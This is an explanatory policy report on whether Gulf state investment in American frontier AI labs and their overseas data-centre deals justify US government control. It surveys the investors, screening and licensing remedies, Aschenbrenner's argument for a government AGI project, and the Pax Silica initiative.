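# Foreign capital and overseas compute deals as grounds for placing AI labs under state control

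## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

By the middle of 2026 MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). All three are American frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. (Google DeepMind is another; xAI became part of SpaceX in early 2026.) Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reports that MGX bought more of Anthropic when the company listed on the Nasdaq in November. Qatar and Saudi Arabia have also put state money into the labs. The labs are helping to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and they sell to customers abroad.

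Some writers argue that AI labs' foreign funding and overseas compute deals show that private firms cannot be trusted with a strategic technology, and that the US government should run the labs or at least direct them. They reason roughly that frontier AI matters to national security, but the labs cannot pay for it out of their own earnings, so they raise money from foreign states and place machines on those states' soil. These writers say that a government that funds a lab or hosts its machines can put pressure on the lab or get access to its models, and that investment screening and export rules are too weak to prevent this.

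The first two steps are fairly hard to dispute. As evidence for the first, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, mentions reports that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The disagreement is over the later steps, which concern how much influence money buys and how well existing law works. The "therefore" also depends on the premise that the US government is less tied to foreign funders than the labs are.

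### Why the labs need so much money and electricity

The AI models these companies sell are stored as very large files of numbers called model weights. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds text into the model, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It does this over trillions of fragments. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that a lab needs many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. One answer costs little, but the total cost grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

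Compute is the industry's word for those chips and the data centres that house them. The chips run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove, so engineers describe a site by the power it draws. A one-gigawatt site, such as the Stargate UAE project in Abu Dhabi, needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

Labs have to commit to most of their compute spending before the revenue arrives. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by June 2026, according to Semafor. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) put OpenAI's long-term obligations to the rest of the technology industry at more than $1.4 trillion. The Gulf states can provide money on a scale that few private investors can match. They also have spare generating capacity and cheap power. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026)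 gives this as a reason why companies built on ever more compute came to see the Gulf monarchies as essential allies. In Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, the head of HUMAIN, which sells compute, claims that its data centres charge customers about 30% less than they would pay elsewhere. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its mind, according to Semafor.

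A foreign government can obtain a model by copying its weights. Customers who send questions over the internet get answers back but never hold the weights. Running a model in a foreign data centre requires a copy of the weights to be there, and training it abroad puts them there from the first day of the run. Powers writes that OpenAI already runs its most advanced open models from data centres in Saudi Arabia, and that xAI will soon train its proprietary models in the kingdom. Anyone may download an open model's weights, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing OpenAI's, but the xAI plan would put secret weights within reach.

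### Who stands behind the Gulf money

The most important investors here are sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and companies those funds have set up.

MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. A council created by the UAE's president announced it in March 2024, and UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names its founding partners as Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and G42, the emirate's main AI company, which builds data centres with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and, according to Quartz (2026), the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. This means the UAE's national security adviser chairs a shareholder in three rival American labs as well as OpenAI's local partner in Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi Media Office notices list four other men,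 including G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as directors of both companies. There is also some American influence over G42, because Microsoft owns a minority stake and its president, Brad Smith, sits on the board.

The chain of control is shorter in Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign fund (PIF, 2026). In May 2025 PIF launched HUMAIN, an AI company, to build data centres and invest in AI firms. PIF owns HUMAIN and the crown prince chairs it, according to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). HUMAIN bought a stake in xAI shortly before xAI's merger with SpaceX, and Fortune (2026) reports that the stake then became SpaceX shares.

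The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. QIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025) describes a government authority whose investment policy needs the approval of a council under the Amir, Qatar's ruler. The Amir also appoints its board and chief executive. The same document states that QIA invests "without political considerations", and QIA adds on its website that the government does not interfere in its business decisions. That assurance is hard to interpret when the board members the Amir named by decree in 2026 include the finance minister and the minister of state for energy (Doha News, 2026).

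In each case, a ruler or a senior member of a ruling family could give the order. This does not show that anyone has done so, or that a lab would have to obey. A fund may hold only a passive stake, meaning a shareholding with no board seat, no access to technical secrets and no say in decisions.

### From screening to ownership

A government that dislikes such ties has many options short of full ownership. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are investment review and export licences, security conditions, a government veto share, a minority stake, and a government-led joint project.

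In the United States, investment review is the job of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that examines incoming foreign investments for national security risk. An export licence is the government permission an American company needs to send controlled goods or technology, such as advanced AI chips, to certain foreign destinations or users. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to both G42 and HUMAIN, and in July 2026 Washington relaxed its restrictions on the UAE (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Remote access complicates licensing because a company can use chips in another country over the internet without importing any.

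Security conditions are terms on which the government lets a deal or a product go ahead. Some bind the foreign partner. Powers describes how negotiations with the Commerce Department under President Biden led G42 to sell its holdings in Chinese technology firms and remove Huawei chips from its data centres, which opened the way to a large Microsoft deal. (G42's shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to another Abu Dhabi vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon, so the break with China was less complete than the sale suggests.) Other terms bind the lab, such as a duty to report large training runs or to let officials test a model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement of this kind, under which labs could give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review calls this "state access without formal state control".

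A veto share, or golden share, lets a government block certain decisions no matter how little of the company it owns. The Trump administration took one in US Steel as part of approving the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. It has since acquired direct holdings in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The R Street Institute, which opposes government shareholdings, uses "golden share" more broadly to mean any partial stake.

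The US government's best-known minority stake is the 9.9% of Intel it acquired in August 2025. In mid-2026, a similar idea surfaced for the labs. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary talks about OpenAI giving the government 5% of the company, with the hope that other labs would follow. Such a deal would probably need an act of Congress. It would also make the government part-owner of a company while it was deciding whether to hold back that company's releases. Fortune (2026) objected to public stakes in firms that lose tens of billions of dollars a year, calling the idea "a bailout in a blazer". *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further, claiming half of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers, and paying the proceeds to the public each year.

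In a government-led joint project, the companies might keep their owners, but officials would set the goals and decide who gets the chips, and the work would move into secure facilities. Full state ownership is nationalization in the ordinary sense. The Cairo Review describes it as unlikely without a crisis, partly because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

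In this report, "state control" means government power to direct a lab's main decisions: what it trains, when it releases a model, whom it sells to and whose money it takes. A government can gain that power through ownership, a legal order or a joint project that it leads. The term refers only to the US government, so a Gulf fund's shareholding is a foreign tie rather than state control. Investment review, export licences, forced sales of shares and most security conditions are lesser remedies, because they deal with a particular tie and leave the lab in private hands. A 5% US government stake falls short of control unless it comes with special rights, while a 50% stake could amount to control, depending on the votes attached.

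Some writers define nationalization much more broadly. Tech Policy Press counts equity stakes, export controls and national security vetoes as the start of nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun. The Cairo Review similarly speaks of "soft nationalization". They have a point that governments are moving toward more control, but the wide definition doesn't help us judge the argument from foreign ties, because if an export licence is already nationalization, we can't ask whether export licences make nationalization unnecessary.

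R Street's objection is harder to dismiss. It holds that even a small public shareholding works as a control mechanism once it brings political influence over business decisions. A government can also control a company's decisions without owning any shares. The Cairo Review reports that in mid-2026 the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, saying it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and the restriction unjustified. While the restriction lasted, the government was making one of the company's main decisions. One such order controls a single release, but a standing power to issue them would be state control in the full sense, whoever owned the shares.

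### Three positions

The first position is to take control. It holds that a firm that depends on foreign states for money and sites cannot be trusted with strategic AI, so the US government should direct it. The second is to screen and license, leaving the labs in private hands and handling each risky tie with a remedy short of state control. The third is to welcome the ties, on the view that Gulf money and electricity help American labs grow and keep the Gulf using American rather than Chinese technology.

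Calls for public ownership often have little to do with the Gulf. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) argues that market incentives turned two labs with public-spirited founders into ordinary corporations guarding investor value. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is about sharing out the gains. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned in June 2026 that momentum lay with people who want to nationalize the labs. He was describing a broad mood, and the argument from foreign ties is one part of it.

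Screening and licensing has support in both parties. Hancock reports that in November 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, both pressed for legislation to tighten chip controls. Neither proposal would change who owns the labs. The White House has leaned towards the third position. Powers, a critic of the policy, says the White House fully supports the Gulf data centres and is keen to spread American technology abroad to secure the market. Rejecting government control, as R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does, is compatible with either of the last two positions.

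In practice, one government can pursue parts of all three. In July 2026, the Trump administration loosened the chip rules for the UAE while holding early talks about taking a stake in OpenAI.

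## The case that foreign ties make private labs unfit to hold strategic AI

The strongest version of this argument draws on *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series. He had worked at OpenAI on how people could keep control of AI much smarter than themselves. The company fired him earlier that year, by his account for a supposed leak, after he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. Al-Sibai, in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* (2024), adds that he had sent managers a memo warning of Chinese espionage. By June he was starting an investment firm built around AI, so he had a financial interest in the industry as well as a quarrel with OpenAI.

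He expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the mental work of a skilled person) in about 2027, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, soon afterwards. He discusses the Gulf in one chapter and government control in another. Joined together, they give an argument with five premises:

1. Frontier AI will decide military power.
2. The labs depend on foreign states for money, sites or sales.
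3. These ties give those states access to the technology or leverage over the labs, or else they show that the labs put funding before the national interest.
4. Remedies short of state control do not cure the problem.
5. The state would be a safer holder.

The first three premises alone do not justify putting the labs under state control. The argument also needs premise 4 to rule out milder remedies and premise 5 to compare the state with the labs, because a transfer would not help if the state handled a dangerous technology even less safely than a careless lab.

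### Military power and the need for foreign money

Premise 1 depends on rapid AI progress. In the podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Patel, 2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that labs would soon use AI to do AI research. They might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers and make ten years of progress in one. The resulting systems would then work on robotics and weapons. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition forces with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years destroyed their opponents at a ratio of about 100 to one. If AI does decades of research in a few years, a lead of a year or two could produce the same mismatch.

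Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that several groups often reach an invention at about the same time, so secrecy might help very little. Aschenbrenner thought even a six-month lead would make a huge difference. People who expect slower progress can agree that AI matters to armies and still doubt that one stolen model would decide a war.

Aschenbrenner only partly accepts premise 2. He told Patel that America has plenty of capital and that Microsoft could issue hundreds of billions of dollars in bonds. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, his chapter on data centres, he writes that the constraints are electricity, land and permits, which America could also supply. He estimates that a 100-gigawatt site, a hundred times the size of Stargate UAE, would need about 1,200 new gas wells and $100 billion of power plants, and that forty drilling rigs could build up the gas supply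 in less than a year. He blames climate pledges and slow permitting for pushing companies towards the Gulf.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argues instead that the projects of 2025 and 2026 are too large for even cash-rich technology giants to finance alone, and that Gulf funds can fill the gap and lower borrowing costs. Both views could be right, because Gulf funds could make borrowing cheaper without being indispensable. But Aschenbrenner's example is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft can sell bonds on that scale only with the large profits it makes from other businesses, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't have. If they replaced Gulf funds with American capital, they might have to depend more on Microsoft or its peers.

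### What a foreign host could do

Aschenbrenner writes that data centres in Gulf autocracies create an "irreversible security risk" because model weights could be copied, the computers could be seized, and the host governments could gain leverage without stealing anything.

The most direct risk of running a model in an overseas data center is that someone copies it. Whoever controls the building can attach instruments to the machines and work out secrets from their power use or electrical emissions, without breaking the software. Physical access makes these side-channel attacks much easier. Aschenbrenner also expects a stolen model to spread, because Gulf states have ties to China and could pass it on.

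He thinks limiting a foreign site to inference would not solve this, because he expects the machines that serve users, which also hold the weights, to outnumber those that train models. Officials would also struggle to tell inference from training. Much of modern training consists of running a model on practice problems and rewarding its better answers, which from the outside looks a lot like serving customers.

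A host government could also seize the computers, since it has police and soldiers on the spot and the American company is protected only by a contract. Aschenbrenner worried that a state holding a quarter of the compute would leave America with only a three-to-one advantage. Chips are much less useful without a good model to run on them, though, and when Patel pressed him on why the ratio mattered, he described a state that had both seized the machines and stolen the weights.

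When both sides know that the host government could copy the model or confiscate the chips, the lab has a reason to keep that government content, so the government may gain something even if it does neither. Aschenbrenner compares this to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. The host's rulers would get what he calls a seat at the AGI table, meaning some say in how the technology develops.

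Patel asked whether Gulf rulers who already wanted the best models had that leverage anyway. Aschenbrenner replied that the UAE could not compete on its own, because it had no leading lab, American export rules limited its supply of chips, and money is hard to turn into progress. This is reassuring about a Gulf state acting alone, but it also weakens his point about leverage, because a funder with no better place to invest can't threaten much by leaving unless it can go to China.

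All three channels depend on a data centre. A shareholding gives a fund neither access to model weights nor a building to seize, so only leverage could apply to the Gulf funds' stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Aschenbrenner's chapter on data centres does not explain how a shareholder would use it.

### The access version and the character version

The argument so far has been the access version of premise 3, in which the foreign tie itself creates the danger, whether or not the lab behaves badly. For example, a host government can seize a data centre even if the people who signed the lease are patriotic.

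Aschenbrenner also criticizes the people who run the labs. In the chapter on lab security in Situational Awareness, he writes that when labs face hard choices about security, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest". His subject there is weak protection against Chinese spies. The character version of premise 3 extends the criticism to foreign money. On this version, a Gulf deal is evidence that the executives who made it are unfit to hold strategic AI, even if the deal itself did no harm.

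The two versions need different proof. The access version requires showing how a particular tie could lead to a particular harm. That means finding out where the weights are, who can enter the building, what rights come with the shares and what the lab would lose if the partner left. The best evidence would be a case in which a lab changed a decision to please a funder. The answer can also differ from deal to deal. xAI's plan to train secret models in Saudi Arabia could turn out to be dangerous while a Qatari fund's shares in Anthropic prove harmless.

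The argument about executives' character needs evidence of a pattern of choices. An advocate would have to show that executives knew their deals would weaken security, made them anyway for the money and had a real alternative, and that officials in their place would have chosen better. Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money looks like a good example, because the company had given national security as a reason to refuse it. But the White House supports the Gulf partnerships, so a lab that joins them is hardly defying the government's view of the national interest, although that view could be wrong.

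The two versions also have conflicting implications for premise 2. If the labs cannot do without Gulf money, then a threat to withdraw it is serious, but accepting the money reveals little about anyone's character. If America has plenty of capital, as Aschenbrenner says, the threat is less serious and the decision to seek Gulf money reflects worse on the labs. An advocate who uses both versions has to show that they apply to different deals or different labs.

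The access and character versions of the argument also lead to different remedies. Cutting a dangerous tie removes the danger it created, so the access version supports state control only if lesser remedies fail or there are too many ties to handle. The character version leads more directly to a change of control, because cutting the tie leaves the same executives in place.

Aschenbrenner's explanation of the labs' conduct partly undercuts that conclusion. He calls weak security a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepted a 10% slowdown for better security would fall behind its rivals, although the country would gain if every lab did the same. This puts the blame more on the labs' incentives than on the people running them, and a rule that bound all the labs equally would address it without the government running any of them. He also points out that quantitative trading firms keep secrets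 that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, so private companies can evidently guard information when their profits depend on it.

### The plan for a bidding war

The most striking evidence for the character version is a story about OpenAI's early years. Aschenbrenner told Patel he had heard from several people that OpenAI's leaders once planned to fund and sell AGI by getting the American, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against each other. He said he had not learned this from his own time at the company and had not seen the memo. He told the story to explain why he distrusted the claim that Gulf states would turn to China if America refused them, which seemed to him another way of playing governments off against each other. Al-Sibai reports that OpenAI responded in 2024 with a general statement that it disagreed with his account of its work.

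A more detailed New Yorker investigation, published in April 2026, dates the episode to 2017, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, had suggested ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed that the company instead enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, an idea staff knew as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because staying out would be dangerous.

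The magazine reviewed documents from the time and found that executives liked the plan and abandoned it only after employees talked of quitting. OpenAI called that description of the discussions "ridiculous" and said that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* (2026).

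Named witnesses and documents now support the story, so it no longer rests on hearsay alone, though one of the witnesses, Clark, works for Anthropic, a competitor. It is harder to judge how much the story proves about the labs of 2026, because OpenAI was a small non-profit in 2017 and dropped the plan within months. The story also does not support the access version, because the lab was the one seeking leverage over governments.

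The staff's threat to leave, a check that a private company already had, stopped the plan. Hedley told The New Yorker that such dissent mattered more to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, than the danger of a war between great powers. Aschenbrenner doubts that the check will last. He expects AI to take over the researchers' work, and once executives no longer need the researchers, a threat to resign will not sway them.

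Landymore also recounts that, from 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. If that is right, Altman was using national rivalry to raise money in Washington too, and a ban on foreign funding would not have prevented it. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast on the investigation from the legal site Lawfare, treat both the plan and Altman's Gulf dealings as national security concerns. They end by asking whether the legal issues are enough to change OpenAI's course.

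### What Aschenbrenner would do instead

Aschenbrenner proposes a much milder response to the Gulf data centres than state control. He wants companies to build in the United States or in allied democracies, and the government to make this easier by loosening environmental and electricity rules. He is less worried about chip factories abroad, which he likens to foreign uranium deposits, whereas he compares a foreign AGI data centre to building and storing finished nuclear weapons overseas.

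He doesn't want to shut out the Gulf states, either. He told Patel there was "some merit" in the warning that they would otherwise support China. He proposes that a small coalition of democracies develop AGI and share the benefits with a wider group that includes dictatorships. The UAE could use AI products and run models a generation behind the best. In return, members of the wider group would agree not to pursue superintelligence themselves. He cites as a precedent Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Under this plan foreign sales are acceptable and even useful, so his case depends little on the part of premise 2 about sales.

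His argument for state control, in *IV. The Project*, rests mainly on other grounds. He thinks no private company can withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models. A security expert had estimated that, even after a crash programme by the labs, China would probably get the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%. He also thinks that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon, and that regulators work too slowly for a period in which the facts change every week.

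This argument supports premise 4 only where the concern is Chinese spies and very fast progress. His chapters do not argue that investment review and export licences for Gulf deals must fail, and in the interview he cited export controls as one reason the UAE could not compete.

He proposes a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies. He compares the relationship to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin and says it need not look like literal nationalization. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide the money, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. Private firms would keep a large role, but the project would still be under state control.

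On premise 5 he is frank about the government's weaknesses. He expects it to start late and clumsily, and he is not confident that it would handle the safety problems well. His list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. His case is that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He seems to mean the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.)

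He describes his main claim as a prediction that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whether people like it or not. Even if the prediction is correct, it would not show that the government should take over.

### Later advocates and their grounds

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Harris and Harris (2025) then asked how such a project might work in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, and their team spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists.

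Harris and Harris write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Their summary lists four challenges: insecure supply chains, weak security at the labs, the risk of losing control of the technology, and the lack of oversight for so much power. None involves Gulf investors or customers, though the first involves another kind of foreign tie, because American data centres depend on Chinese components that an adversary could tamper with. But they acknowledge that a national project built from the same parts would have the same problem.

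Their report also contains evidence for something like the character version. Researchers told them that executives at some leading labs had rejected calls for better security. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger and expected a light penalty at most from the government, but said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Harris and Harris do not treat outright nationalization as settled, and many of their recommendations could be carried out without a national project.

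Advocates of nationalization in 2026 mostly argue from ownership and fairness. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that the labs built their models from humanity's collective work, and that any public bailout should bring public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders gives a similar reason for taking half the stock of the major AI companies, in a passage quoted by Reason (2026), which attacks the plan as unconstitutional. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to what market incentives have done to the labs. These arguments would be just as strong if every investor were American. Fortune links the mood that Alex Karp warned of to anger over layoffs that companies blame on AI.

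The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) applies the language of national security to the owners of AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports because, as he describes it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When some readers took the column for a defence of bailouts, he reprinted it as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* with a preface saying that the owners should get nothing.

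Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty, by which he means the public's power over American billionaires rather than America's independence from foreign states. He would have the government use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argues that only the state has enough power to match the AI companies, though he also writes that their owners are trying to make the state dependent on AI.

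## The case for leaving the labs in private hands

Ackerman wants the state to confiscate the AI companies because he objects to their owners. Someone who worries about a data centre in Saudi Arabia, or about a Qatari fund's shares in Anthropic, has a narrower complaint and may want an equally narrow remedy. Others have no complaint, because they think the Gulf deals make America stronger. Both camps would leave the labs in private hands, but their reasons often conflict.

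### Acting on the deal

The first camp argues that a takeover is out of proportion to the danger. The government can refuse an export licence for a dangerous shipment of chips or make a dangerous shareholder sell, and either step removes the foreign tie while leaving the rest of the company alone. A takeover would also remove the tie, but officials would then have to decide what the lab trains, whom it hires and what it charges, and most of those decisions have nothing to do with foreign capital or overseas compute. On this view, anyone who wants state control has to say what danger would remain after the narrower step.

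The most detailed version of such a remedy comes from two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned that the United States, having freed itself from dependence on the region's oil, should not come to depend on the region for AI. When Trump signed his agreements in the Gulf a week later, they responded with *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), which sets out tests for telling a good deal from a bad one. All their remedies are terms that Washington could write into a deal. The second article does not discuss nationalization, so the argument from proportion is partly a reconstruction.

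The two Carnegie fellows look first at quantity, which they count in H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. In May 2025 the world's largest AI data centre, xAI's, reportedly had about 200,000. Exports of tens of thousands over two or three years seemed manageable to them. That many chips would be enough for some alarming work, such as modelling nuclear weapons, but a state that wanted to do this could rent that many over the internet. HUMAIN's first order was for 18,000 newer chips, equal to perhaps 45,000 H100s. More than about 400,000 within two years would put a Gulf company on course to build frontier-scale data centres, and the million or more that officials were considering for G42 could make up the largest training cluster anywhere. Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly, since the biggest sites keep growing and better methods let smaller ones do more.

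Who receives the chips also matters. If several competing companies share them, a ruler who wanted to train one enormous model would have to seize the sites and join them together, which is hard. If one or two companies get most of the chips, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would prefer those companies to be American firms' subsidiaries or joint ventures with them, because Washington could then hold an American company responsible. They concede that American companies see little of what their customers do with rented chips, and that the two governments might still disagree about which has the final say over a model running in Abu Dhabi.

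Their security terms would require the buyer to cut ownership links with China, remove Huawei equipment, report where the chips are and ask permission before transferring them. Chinese customers could not use the chips remotely to train advanced models. The two fellows would still let those customers buy ordinary cloud services, because they think America benefits when Chinese firms depend on computers outside China.

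Supporters of screening and licensing rely mainly on the threat of refusing the next licence to enforce their conditions. AI chips last three to five years, so a Gulf company that broke its promises could expect to be unable to replace its chips as they aged. This is a strong threat if AI develops at an ordinary pace. If Aschenbrenner's timetable is right, a partner could get what it wanted from its chips long before they wore out, and refusing a licence would not bring back stolen model weights. Much of the disagreement between supporters of licensing and supporters of state control stems from how fast they expect AI to develop.

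A deal can also win concessions that a change of ownership at OpenAI would not bring by itself. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would prioritise stopping Gulf state funds from investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. They suggest that Washington could also ask the UAE and Saudi Arabia to end joint military exercises with China, which both had held in the previous two years. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* makes a similar case for attaching conditions and for steering Gulf capital towards American priorities. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, proposed that advanced chips for export should carry a mechanism for checking their location. His proposal, like those that Schumer and Moolenaar backed in November 2026, applies to the chips and would not change who owns the labs.

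Someone has to check that conditions are being met. The American Security Project, a think tank, points out that the Commerce Department bureau in charge of chip licences lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, three years after an outside estimate that it needed $25 million more. This is a serious failing of Washington's screening policy in practice, but a much weaker reason for state control, because it could be fixed for relatively little money. The two sums together are about what Anthropic was spending on compute each day in mid-2026. A government that will not pay for enough inspectors also seems unlikely to run a whole lab well.

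Licensing also lets officials reconsider a deal after it is made. After the 2025 deals, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that officials who had lost the argument might slow approvals, add monitoring conditions or try to reopen the agreements. An administration can use the same flexibility to relax the terms.

In a June 2026 piece for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues against government control of AI mostly on grounds of competition and free markets, but part of his argument also applies to concerns about foreign ties. He rejects the plans of national security hawks, among others, and argues that when the government owns part of an industry, officials end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. If he is right that this slows innovation, a takeover meant to keep America's lead out of foreign hands would shrink that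 lead. Thierer prefers to address AI's risks through rules that apply to everyone. His argument is weakest where the danger is theft, since a country may reasonably prefer slower progress to faster progress that a rival can copy.

### The ties as an American advantage

The Trump administration's case for the deals starts with China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued that chip sales could "shift the balance of power in the region" and that the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", according to Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025). His argument relied on commercial lock-in. Engineers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving to a rival's chips means rewriting and retesting much of it, so a country that fills its first large data centres with Nvidia chips will probably buy the next generation from Nvidia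 too.

In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a briefing for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) described the November 2025 chip approvals as a "plug-and-play" framework that the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could use to connect to American AI. He argued that setting the standards early would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

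The other half of the case is about money and electricity. In the 2025 agreement, the Emiratis promised to help pay for data centres in the United States with as much capacity as the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (2025), written for SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi concluded that the Saudi and Emirati deals would add to the compute available to America. They called the security concerns real, but thought Washington could deal with all of them. Sam Altman went further and dismissed fears about Gulf partners as "naïve", according to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*, though OpenAI stood to gain a great deal from the partnership.

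The promised money may be less than it seems. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that headline investment figures often include projects that were already under way, and that optimistic projections tend to prove too high when examined. They think it would be a mistake to trade large numbers of chips for such promises. The overseas electricity is real, but its value to America depends on how quickly American companies could get the same power at home. Aschenbrenner expects looser permit rules to make that power available quickly, but a lab has to train its next model with the permits and power lines it has now.

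Lock-in can also bind the seller, since American labs could come to rely on Gulf sites as the Gulf relies on American chips. Just Security quotes an unnamed administration official who said that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE rather than the United States. A country hosting such a facility could interrupt a lab's work at once by cutting the power, whereas an American refusal to sell more chips would take years to have its full effect. The site would also be exposed to the region's wars. Phenomenal World (2026) recounts that Iran responded to the American and Israeli war against it by bombing Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

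### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department made this second position part of its diplomacy by launching Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chip factories to energy and shipping. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints a passage of the founding declaration about protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control by countries or entities of concern". Qatar and the UAE, two of the three Gulf states with money in the frontier labs, have also signed the declaration. They were the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*.

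The group grew quickly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after its second summit in June 2026, where 35 economies also signed a statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, told the summit that governments should look at AI as an opportunity and not approach it "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

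The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 put more weight on protection. Its ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to safeguard critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, and sensitive technology, including software, knowledge and manufacturing skill that would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. They also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

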